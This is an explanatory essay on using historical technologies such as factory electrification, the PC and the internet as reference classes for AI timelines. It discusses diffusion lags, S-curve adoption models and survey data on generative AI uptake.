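# Historical technologies as reference classes for AI timelines: the common errors and how far they move the forecast

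## What a reference class is, and where adoption enters an AI timeline

An AI timeline is a forecast of the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated capability or has a stated effect on the world. Many forecasters pick an earlier technology, such as electricity, the personal computer, the internet or the smartphone, look up how long it took to spread, and expect AI to spread at a similar pace. A reference class is the set of past cases on which such a forecast is based. The choice of set matters a great deal because earlier technologies spread at very different speeds.

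Writers on AI often cite two comparisons as if each settled how long AI will take. When American factories adopted electric power, productivity gains across manufacturing lagged the first installations by two to four decades, which suggests that AI will need decades too. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, reached 100 million users within two months, which suggests a few years at most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, puts the two in the same paragraph. The figures don't contradict each other, since one measures manufacturing productivity and the other counts users, but a forecaster who needs a single number has to rely on one or the other.

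### Forecasting from past cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells the founding story of the method in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox answered that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. Fox had guessed two years along with everybody else, but the book took eight years.

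Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's guess the inside view, because it started from the details of the project, and Fox's answer the outside view, because it started from how similar projects had turned out. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figure a fluke, and he expects the outside view to be roughly right only "if the reference class is properly chosen".

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, turned the idea into a procedure. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) sets out three steps: gather a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The first practical use was for Line 2 of a planned tram in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent for contingencies and optimism, about £320 million in all. The engineering firm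 Ove Arup, which reviewed the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, compared it with past rail projects, a class of 46 according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). Half of such projects overran by more than 40 per cent, and a fifth by more than 57 per cent. Adding those percentages to the base cost gave a budget of £357 million for an even chance of covering the cost, and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance.

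Arup did the sum for rail only. The table applies Flyvbjerg's percentages for the other classes to the same £255 million.

| Class of past projects | Addition for an even chance of staying in budget | Budget | Addition for an 80 per cent chance | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | £293m | 32% | £337m |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | £314m | 55% | £395m |
| Rail | 40% | £357m | 57% | £400m |

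At even odds, the promoters' £320 million looks cautious if a tram is classed as a road scheme and optimistic if it is classed as a railway. Similar projects can fall into different classes. Flyvbjerg's list counts a guided bus on wheels as a road project and a guided bus on tracks as a rail project, so the same £255 million would need another £38 million as a road project or £102 million as a rail project.

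The rail class did well here. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) put the tram's eventual overrun at 52 per cent in real terms, which is between the two rail figures and higher than the overrun on nine in ten road projects. But this is one case, assessed by an advocate of the method, and the match is loose because the 52 per cent is for the whole tram project and the 2004 figure is for Line 2. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found a generally positive record with exceptions. A long study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement in the project's estimates, and a study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to switch to the method. In one comparison, the method outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

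AI is a hard case for this method. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects. A forecaster who compares AI with electricity has one case, and adding computers and the internet makes three, which is too few for a meaningful distribution. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for "new and unfamiliar technologies". Cantarelli and colleagues describe the same problem with nuclear fusion plants. Nobody has built one, so cost estimators have to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity, and someone has to judge which projects are similar.

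### The reference class problem

Philosophers have worried about this since the nineteenth century, when the logician John Venn pointed out that any individual belongs to indefinitely many classes. The frequency of an outcome differs from class to class, and the data alone don't determine which frequency applies to the individual. The twentieth-century philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

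That advice is little help with AI, because the narrowest class that contains today's AI has only one member, today's AI itself, which is still spreading. A large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can then write and converse) also belongs to several broader classes. It is software, a consumer service, a general-purpose technology (one that most of the economy can use), and a substitute for some kinds of paid work. Each class has its own precedents and typical delay.

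Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that calling a forecast a degree of belief does not remove the need for a reference class. Most philosophers had treated the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues that rival views face versions of it too, including subjectivism, the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. So someone forecasting AI who declines to name a comparison has usually still made one.

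*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot resolve it for a single case. A partial solution is enough for an insurer with a million customers, but it doesn't help forecast the spread of AI, which happens only once.

### Four stages and a curve

Part of the confusion about speed arises because people use "adoption" for several different events. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish these events in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "invention" to mean the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" to mean the development of products that people and firms can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion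 is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Diffusion may require firms to reorganise or laws and customs to change.

Any of these steps can be the slow one. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess after hours of play against itself. Developers of self-driving cars have relied on a similar loop, in which better driving yields data that improves the driving further, but the process took over two decades because nobody can safely let a bad driver learn on public roads. That delay falls between invention and innovation. Other delays come later. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a free product anyone can open today takes time to matter, since people have to change how they work. In these terms, the figure for electric factories measures how long diffusion took, while the figure for ChatGPT measures the early adoption of one product.

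Forecasters usually draw adoption as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again. The standard formula for it is the logistic function:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(ln 81 / D)(t − m)))

Here A(t) is the share of people or firms that use the technology in year t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. The midpoint m is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. The takeover time D is the number of years adoption takes to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling. The formula includes ln 81 (about 4.39) because the exponential term falls from 9 at a tenth of the ceiling to 1/9 at nine tenths, a factor of 81. For example, if 80 per cent of firms will eventually use a tool, with a takeover time of 20 years and a midpoint in 2040, then 8 per cent use it in 2030, 40 per cent in 2040 and 72 per cent in 2050.

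Two properties of the curve cause trouble for forecasts. First, the takeover time leaves out the early years. Going from 1 to 10 per cent of the ceiling takes a further 0.55 × D, or 11 years in the example, so a forecaster who starts counting at 1 per cent reports a much longer delay than one who starts at 10 per cent. Second, early data contain very little information about the ceiling. Far below K the curve is almost pure exponential growth, so a forecaster can double K, move the midpoint 0.16 × D later, and fit the early numbers nearly as well. At that stage the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from something else, usually a past technology.

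A good fit to the past is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* (Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel, 1996) uses the same three quantities to describe the rise of life expectancy in Norway, with a gain of 39 years as the ceiling, 1930 as the midpoint and 113 years as the duration. The curve follows the record closely, but the paper also acknowledges that earlier researchers had found the same function inadequate for whole human populations.

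### Two dates in one timeline

A forecast of when AI will change the economy adds an adoption lag to the date at which AI can do something. The adoption lag is the time from that date until use reaches a stated level. Suppose two forecasters agree that the capability arrives in 2030 and that use stands at 1 per cent of its ceiling that year. One assumes a takeover time of 30 years, based on electricity-like precedents, and forecasts that use will reach half its ceiling around 2061. The other assumes 10 years, based on recent software, and gets a date around 2040. The difference of about 20 years comes entirely from their choice of precedent.

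Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It then enters widely used products, and later its effects on productivity, labour markets or security become measurable. They note that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. By AGI they mean roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people.

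Most forecasting methods aim at the first date. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition ends with "Think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, the latter thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

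The same survey asked about the full automation of labour and got a median of 2116. It is safer to attribute the 69-year gap between the two answers to how the question was worded than to read it as the researchers' estimate of the adoption lag, because Grace and colleagues present their milestones as forecasts of feasibility. The survey therefore contains no forecast of adoption. Sarma and colleagues list the gap as a wording effect in their chapter on methods, but they come close to treating it as an adoption lag in their summary, where they write that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability.

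A historical argument about slow diffusion therefore cannot refute a timeline of this sort. Narayanan and Kapoor state that their case for slow impact holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so it gives no reason to move the 2047 date in either direction. The argument does bear on forecasts of "transformative AI", which the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky defined by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Those forecasts include the adoption lag. For some purposes, though, the date that matters is when the capability arrives, since a system that can help with cyberattacks is dangerous well before most firms have found a use for it.

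A weakness of the sum is that its two terms may not be independent. A sufficiently capable system could help with its own deployment, which would shorten the lag as capability grew.

### The dispute over the lag

That possibility is central to what Sarma and colleagues call "the diffusion crux", one of three questions they think disagreement about AGI depends on. The diffusion crux is how quickly AI will transform the economy and society if it reaches AGI-level capability. The other two questions are whether present methods can reach AGI and how fast capabilities would grow afterwards.

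They report that the rapid side starts from the speed of ChatGPT's uptake but relies mostly on what it expects from later systems. Highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own use, while firms and states that waited would lose out to competitors. The slow side answers that better software does not speed up regulators, liability rules or office routines, that factories and robots take time to build, and that the public may resist. On this view, the right measure is how deeply AI is integrated into the economy, rather than how many people have signed up.

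Sarma and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Consultants with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities and worse work on tasks outside them. Experienced programmers in a trial by the evaluation group METR took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up by 20 per cent. Danish labour statistics showed almost no effect through early 2024. These findings concern tools from 2023 to early 2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. Even at the time, they could not show which of the two camps was right, because an economy in which AI spreads slowly looks the same in the early statistics as one in which firms are still making investments that will pay off later. Sarma and colleagues doubt that small increments of data will settle the matter, and think it may stay open until systems far more capable than today's run into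 real barriers.

So people who hold what they call the economic sceptic's position, with short timelines for the technology and long ones for its effects, are consistent. People who expect rapid effects have a harder time reconciling their two arguments. If AGI is so unlike earlier technologies that we can learn nothing about it from electricity, then we can learn little about it from the uptake of a 2022 chatbot, which had none of the abilities in question. They therefore can't use ChatGPT's user numbers to support the argument that capable systems will deploy themselves. People who expect slow effects also need a reason to think that the delays came from the factories and offices that had to change, and not from the limits of the machines. If the machines' limits caused the delays, a better machine should shorten them.

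## The case for decades: electricity and the factory

The case for a long lag rests mainly on the electrification of American factories, as the economic historian Paul David described it.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that much the same had been true of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. He restated and defended the argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). He wrote that a new general-purpose technology needs new plant, skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits, and that putting all of these in place typically takes decades.

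Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still made up well under 0.5% of the power capacity in American manufacturing, and David found that productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

### From one shaft to many motors

Warren Devine, an energy analyst at Oak Ridge, reconstructed the change from the engineering journals of the time. The productivity figures below come from his *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), and the electric shares are calculated from the motor capacities in his *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982).

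| Year | Electric share of the capacity driving factory machines | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 electricity's share of factory power doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next ten years output per hour rose by 72 per cent, and output per unit of capital, which had been falling for four decades, rose by half.

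Devine explains the pattern by how factories used their power. In most factories of the 1880s, a single waterwheel or steam engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts linked these to shorter shafts, and more belts linked those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop a room or the entire plant.

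The first factory motors replaced the engine and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, but the work inside stayed the same.

During the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's plant at Schenectady ran 43 motors this way, spread over perhaps 40 workshops. A workshop could now stop on its own, or work late without turning the shafts in all the others. The Morris Safe Company estimated that its new plant burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal than the old one. This saving had little effect on total costs, because fuel for power made up only about half a per cent to three per cent of the cost of a finished product.

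The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could arrange its machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere, light the floor properly and keep each machine at a steady speed. The US Government Printing Office, which had switched its presses to unit drive by 1899, credited the change with a 15 per cent increase in output. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that factories often produced 20 or 30 per cent more with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

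### How much of the delay came from the factories

Engineers had published the gains from unit drive by about 1900, but the productivity boom did not come until after 1919. Part of the reason was cost, because unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, as each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. A manager comparing power bills would have seen little reason to pay for that, since the benefit was in output, and mostly in factories that had rearranged the work. Engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, and some older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

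Some of the delay also came from the technology itself. Direct-current motors before 1885 usually produced less than one horsepower. The alternating-current motor, on sale from 1892, was cheaper and sturdier, but it could not change speed without losing performance, so it was unsuitable for many tools until factories adopted more specialised tools. David himself dates the main components of a universal power supply to about 1902 or 1903. The real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 per cent a year from 1902 to 1912 and 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920.

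On these dates, roughly the first twenty of the forty years were spent partly on making electricity good and cheap enough, so the delay due mainly to factories is closer to two decades than four. That is still a long time, but a forecaster who applies the full forty years to AI assumes that AI today is about as immature as electric power was in the 1880s.

There is also some doubt about how much electricity contributed to the 1920s boom. Devine notes that the boom coincided with the maturing of large companies run by salaried managers, who could coordinate the flow of goods between units. In the early 1920s, Henry Ford cut the time from ore at the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4 by controlling mines, ships and railways as well as factory floors. Electric drive helped firms reorganise, but they also had other reasons to do so.

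### The same argument for AI

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply David's history to AI and expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They separately consider uses where mistakes do serious harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on dangerous uses is a list of about 50 applications in which software predicts a person's behavior to inform a decision about that person. Examples include predicting crime, insurance claims and the mistreatment of children. Most of the applications use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a small set of hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor found few that use modern machine learning and none that use the newest kinds.

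They attribute this mainly to safety, because testers struggle to predict how a complicated model will fail. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the model could partly copy the doctor's diagnosis. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration make this kind of caution a legal requirement.

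This is good evidence that a lag exists where errors have serious consequences, but weaker evidence about its cause. Simple regressions may also remain in use because more complex models predict human behaviour only slightly better. If so, a much better model would shorten the lag. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the reasons for the lag need more empirical work.

Their argument about ordinary uses is closer to David's. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so each firm has to find out by trial how AI fits its work, and privacy worries limit what firms can learn from one another. Electrified factories needed new floor plans and new ways of hiring and training, which they could develop only by experiment. Many people who have tried AI use it for only a small share of their working hours. And when a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to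 other work, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a large part of the economy to be automated at a single moment.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later shortened their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long causal chain runs from better AI to effects on society, and that the benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving itself. They call this a very weak claim and add that anyone who accepts the chain accepts the thesis, whatever specific effects that person expects.

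I think most readers would accept the chain.

But the chain doesn't determine how long the process takes, so someone could accept every link and still expect the whole process to take five years. The forecast of decades comes from the precedents that Narayanan and Kapoor cite: electricity, computers and the internet.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, the technology studies scholar Lee Vinsel calls the adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) "totally normal" so far. In his account, hype prompts people to experiment with a new tool, early adopters show what it can do, and most others wait until it is plainly useful and its price has fallen. People trust their own experience over the hype and stop using tools that disappoint them.

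Vinsel says we know by now that the tools are useful for historical research. But his talk includes no adoption figures, and his model describes the order in which people adopt, not the speed, so a normal process could take eight years or thirty.

### What the 45-year average measures

Electricity is one case, and the best-known attempt to average over many is Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with large differences between technologies and between countries. Their 2008 draft gives 47 years.

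The method relies on a technology's diffusion curve looking much the same in every country once it is shifted sideways and up or down. Comin and Hobijn use a model to turn the sideways shift into an arrival date, and the lag is the time from invention to that date. The follow-up study *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) uses the vertical shift to estimate how intensively a country uses the technology after it arrives.

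The 45-year average covers both rich and poor countries, so it shouldn't be read as the time the United States needs to take up AI. In an earlier study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Comin and Hobijn found that most of the technologies they considered started in advanced economies and spread to other countries only later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology reaches 30 rich countries after 10 years and the other 136 after 53 years. The average is 45 years, even though the rich countries waited only 10.

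Old technologies also push the average up. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) cites mean lags of 130 years for spindles, which the researchers date to 1779, and 110 years for ships, which they date to 1788. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the sample to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, and finds an average lag of 41 years.

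The 45-year figure can also mislead in the other direction, because it covers only the time until a technology arrives in a country, not the years it then takes to spread. Generative AI has already arrived in rich countries, so the figure is almost no help in forecasting how long it will take to spread through them.

Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than old ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which they wrote with Emilie Rovito, found that countries converged three times faster on technologies developed since 1925 than on earlier ones. Convergence measures how quickly the laggards catch up with the leaders, not how quickly the leaders adopt. Still, anyone who cites the long average as evidence of slow diffusion should also account for the trend toward faster adoption in the same research.

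### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Most of these arguments assume that AI belongs in the same class as electricity. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) treat this as an open question and compare generative AI with three inventions.

The light bulb made workplaces safer and easier to see in. It raised productivity growth as it spread, but the extra growth stopped once every workplace had bulbs. The dynamo stands for general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions, so that one wave of gains follows another. The microscope stands for inventions that make research more efficient, which can raise growth for as long as the research continues.

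Baily and colleagues found that use of generative AI is rising across industries, that developers have built new products on it, such as agents that write and test code, and that the underlying models and chips keep getting better and cheaper. In 2025 they concluded that there was "substantial evidence" that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) instead called it "suggestive evidence".

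The exercise is useful because it gives reasons for the choice of class that a critic can dispute one by one, but it does not produce a date. The three classes differ in how long the extra growth lasts, and a timeline also needs a start date. The 2025 paper notes only in general terms that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, admit to "great uncertainty" about the time frame. Their list of general-purpose technologies is also a small and odd reference class. It has 16 entries, fewer than the 20 to 30 cases that Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend, and it includes writing, iron and the domestication of plants.

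Comparing AI to the microscope rather than the dynamo could also change how soon we expect its effects. The dynamo had to spread through thousands of factories before it affected national statistics, whereas a research tool has to reach only laboratories, although their discoveries must then spread too.

### Does AI need a new factory?

The obvious objection to the electricity comparison is that factories had to buy motors, string wires and put up new buildings, whereas people can use AI through networks and devices they already have.

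Defenders of the comparison reply that reorganising the work, rather than installing the wiring, was what took factories so long. Taftville, for example, installed electric motors but kept its shafts. The big gains came only with a new arrangement of the work, and an organisation that gets AI over the internet still has to find one.

David's account of the personal computer supports this reply better than the factories do, because offices did not need rebuilding to use one. By 1990 many firms had bought personal computers but used them as terminals for the old mainframe, the large central computer. Staff produced nicer documents and handled more data entry, but the organisation of work barely changed. David thinks firms began with whatever was organisationally easiest, and he compares the result to group drive, where new equipment was added to the old system without replacing it.

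The reply only partly answers the objection. In the factories, reorganisation is hard to separate from construction, because a new layout often required a new building and always required more motors. A firm that reorganises around software avoids most of that expense. The factory record therefore probably overstates how long reorganisation takes when nothing has to be built, though we can't tell from it by how much.

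Another objection, from the economist Jack Triplett, was that computers had become cheaper so much faster than electricity that the old timescale was irrelevant. David replied with an estimate that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 1993, not far from electricity's long-run 7 per cent. The gap is wider for AI, since the price of a unit of computing on graphics chips fell by more than a fifth every year from 2007 to 2024, on Baily and colleagues' figures. David's more fundamental answer was that the pace in both cases depended on how hard it was to change everything around the new technology, not on price. If he is right, cheap computing will not speed AI up much.

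David also tried to show that computers and motors had spread equally fast. On a simple count, computers spread faster. The electric share of factory power took 25 years to rise from about 0.5 to 38 per cent, while the computer share of equipment services made the same rise in 18 years, the last five of them extrapolated. He preferred to compare computers with "secondary" motors, his stand-in for unit drive. He said the share of these motors grew by 26.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, compared with 26.4 per cent for computers.

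Devine's tables do not support this. Secondary motors made up 3 per cent of drive capacity in 1899. If their share had grown by 26.2 per cent a year, it would have reached nearly 100 per cent by 1914. The actual share was between 16 and 25 per cent, so it grew by 12 to 15 per cent a year, about half the rate for computers. Devine also defines secondary motors as those running on power the factory generated itself, so they are a doubtful proxy for unit drive.

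The error does little harm to David's main argument, because he never based a forecast on the match. He warned that numerical resemblances between the two cases were probably coincidence, and that nobody could predict the computer's path from the dynamo's curve. In his view, the history showed that it was too early in 1990 to be disappointed with computers, but it did not show that a productivity surge had to come, or when.

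## The case for years: generative AI against the PC and the internet

The case for a short lag also starts from the personal computer (PC). David looked at how slowly offices reorganised around the PC, whereas people who expect AI to spread quickly look at how many people used the PC in its first years. Generative AI is well ahead of the PC on that measure.

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) found from a national survey that 45 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Counting from the launch of each technology's first mass-market product, they conclude that generative AI spread faster at work than the PC did, and that its lead in overall adoption over both the PC and the internet is even larger.

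### Repeating the 1984 question

In October 1984 the US government added a question to its monthly labour force survey, asking whether people directly used a computer for their job. In an earlier working paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) copied this question but asked about generative AI instead of computers and dropped the word "directly", as the government later did. They put it to an online panel that mirrors the government survey and received more than 10,000 responses in August and November 2024. Respondents first read a definition of generative AI that included ChatGPT among its examples. A quarter had never heard of generative AI and skipped the remaining questions, so the survey probably misses some people who use it inside other software without knowing.

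People who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with new technology than the average American. The Pew Research Center recruits by postal address and includes people without internet access. It found that 27 per cent of working-age adults had tried ChatGPT by February 2024, close to the 29 per cent in the panel later that year.

Three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, about 20 per cent of working-age adults used a computer. Internet use reached 20 per cent two years after the network opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and 60 per cent after seven. Generative AI reached 45 per cent after two years. The comparison may understate AI's lead over the PC, because the 1984 question was about "a computer", so the figure includes office staff who used mainframe terminals, which existed well before the IBM PC.

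Similar kinds of workers were the first to use generative AI and the PC. In 2024 about 40 per cent of workers with degrees used generative AI on the job, against about 20 per cent of those without, and the split for computers in 1984 was very similar. Younger workers led in both cases. However, men lead in using AI, while women led in using computers, which secretaries took up early. For office work, these similarities make the PC a more natural precedent than the electric motor, though they do not imply a similar pace of adoption.

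### Forty per cent or forty-five

The February 2025 version of the working paper gave lower figures, with about 40 per cent of adults using generative AI. Bick and colleagues concluded that it had spread at work only as fast as the PC, since 27 per cent of workers used AI after two years and 25 per cent used computers after three.

The later increase came from a change in the order of the survey questions. The three economists revised their 2024 results because of it, according to a notice on their St. Louis Fed post, *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). In the revised series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 33 per cent of workers used generative AI in August 2024 and 31 per cent in November. The revision raised AI's lead over computer use at work in 1984 from two points to about seven, so most of that lead is an effect of question order.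 The new order may well be better, but nobody can test how much reordering the 1984 questionnaire would have changed the computer figure.

In an October 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues already reported 45 per cent but still described work use as spreading "as fast as" the PC. Their published article has the same headline figures but describes the spread as faster.

### Where use stands now

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which the three economists run, reports that 60.8 per cent of working-age adults used generative AI in August 2026. The earlier rows in the table below come from the work series and its companion, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

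| Survey wave | Adults using generative AI | Workers using it for their job |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% |

The share of adults using generative AI rose from almost zero to 45 per cent in the 21 months after ChatGPT's release. It rose by 17 points in the next 21 months, although an S-curve that ends at 100 per cent should be near its steepest at those levels. If everyone eventually uses generative AI, the rise from August 2024 to May 2026 implies a takeover time of about 11 years for use of any kind and about 15 years for use at work. That is far quicker than electricity, but much slower than the pace of the first two years suggested.

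The tracker also includes the claim that generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time the PC took. Harvard University dates that claim to August 2026, when its own figure for workers was 40.5 per cent. The 44 per cent fits the spring of 2026 instead, between a February reading of 43.4 and a May reading of 45.2. Adoption among workers therefore reached that level a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch, then fell back below it. If the PC took three times as long, it got there around 1991. Assuming PC adoption rose in a straight line from its 1984 figure to that date, AI was at its August 2026 level after about two fifths of the time the PC took to reach it. That is still a large lead, but smaller than the one the tracker claims.

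The fall in August matters more for forecasts. With about 3,500 workers in a wave, as in 2024, a drop of nearly five points is larger than chance would usually produce. But other polling, reported in Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, shows the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rising from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August. One wave isn't enough to tell a real retreat from a quirk of the survey. Still, ending the calculation for work in August 2026 instead of May raises the takeover time from 15 years to 28.

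### Nothing to install

Bick and colleagues suggest that low cost explains much of the speed of generative AI's adoption. A computer user in the 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, and an early internet user needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT is free or cheap and requires no technical skill.

Payment records fit this explanation. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card transactions covering 174 million consumers and found that about 2.9 per cent of US consumers paid for at least one major generative AI service in April 2026. About 60 per cent of working-age adults use the technology, so perhaps one user in twenty pays for it personally.

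Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, add that AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and that people can use it by typing or speaking. They work for Anthropic, which sells the Claude models. They note that electricity reached farm households over 30 years after it reached cities, and that the PC went on sale to the mass market in 1981 but took another 20 years to reach most American homes. The internet took around five years to reach a level of use that AI reached in two.

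These comparisons support the explanation better than they support any particular speed of adoption, because farms had to wait for power lines. The internet comparison comes from Bick and colleagues, so it is not separate evidence.

If phones and networks were enough to explain AI's fast adoption, poor countries should be adopting it almost as fast as rich ones. But Appel and colleagues found that India's use of Claude was about a quarter of the level expected from its working-age population and Nigeria's was a fifth, while Singapore's was more than four times the expected level. Claude is only one product, and other free chatbots may have spread more evenly.

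### Upgrades for people who already use it

Factories had to buy new motors to adopt unit drive, but a company whose software already calls an AI model can often switch to a better one with little work. Improvements may therefore reach existing users much faster than the technology first reached them.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested this in *After the ChatGPT Moment*, using data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. Almost all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months. Epoch AI compares this with phone updates. Half of eligible iPhones moved from iOS 17 to iOS 18 in about five weeks, and 70 per cent had done so after about five months. Users of Google's models switched more slowly. Gemini 2.0 Flash remained the most used Gemini model after several 2.5 versions came out, though its share fell from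 100 per cent to below half within about a month. Epoch AI also found that ChatGPT had outpaced the trend for household technologies.

Egan and colleagues see something similar among consumers, who switch between paid AI services more often around major model releases.

This is a good reason to expect a shorter lag for future systems. If a much more capable model arrives in 2030, it won't have to start from zero users, as ChatGPT did. But the OpenRouter data cover developers who had already built a model into their software and were paying for it. Most people use free plans. In April 2025 about 95 per cent of ChatGPT's users did, and free plans then mostly offered models well short of the best.

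### Home and work

The early lead over the PC came mostly from use outside work. In the working paper, 34 per cent of adults used generative AI outside their jobs after two years, compared with 5 per cent who used a computer at home after three. The gap at work was two percentage points. Personal use has stayed ahead since, reaching 54.8 per cent of working-age adults in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

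Low cost explains this pattern well. In 1984 a family had to pay for its own computer, while an office worker used one the employer had bought, so free access removes a much bigger obstacle at home than at work. Egan and colleagues found that consumers are highly sensitive to price. Appel and colleagues found only weak price sensitivity among businesses that build Claude into their own software. They suggest that a bigger obstacle for some firms is giving the model the information it needs, which may require costly changes to their data and organisation. David made a similar argument about factories.

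Bick and colleagues also warn that equal adoption rates at work don't imply equal benefits. An employer who bought computers in 1984 presumably expected them to pay for themselves, but a worker risks very little by opening a free chatbot.

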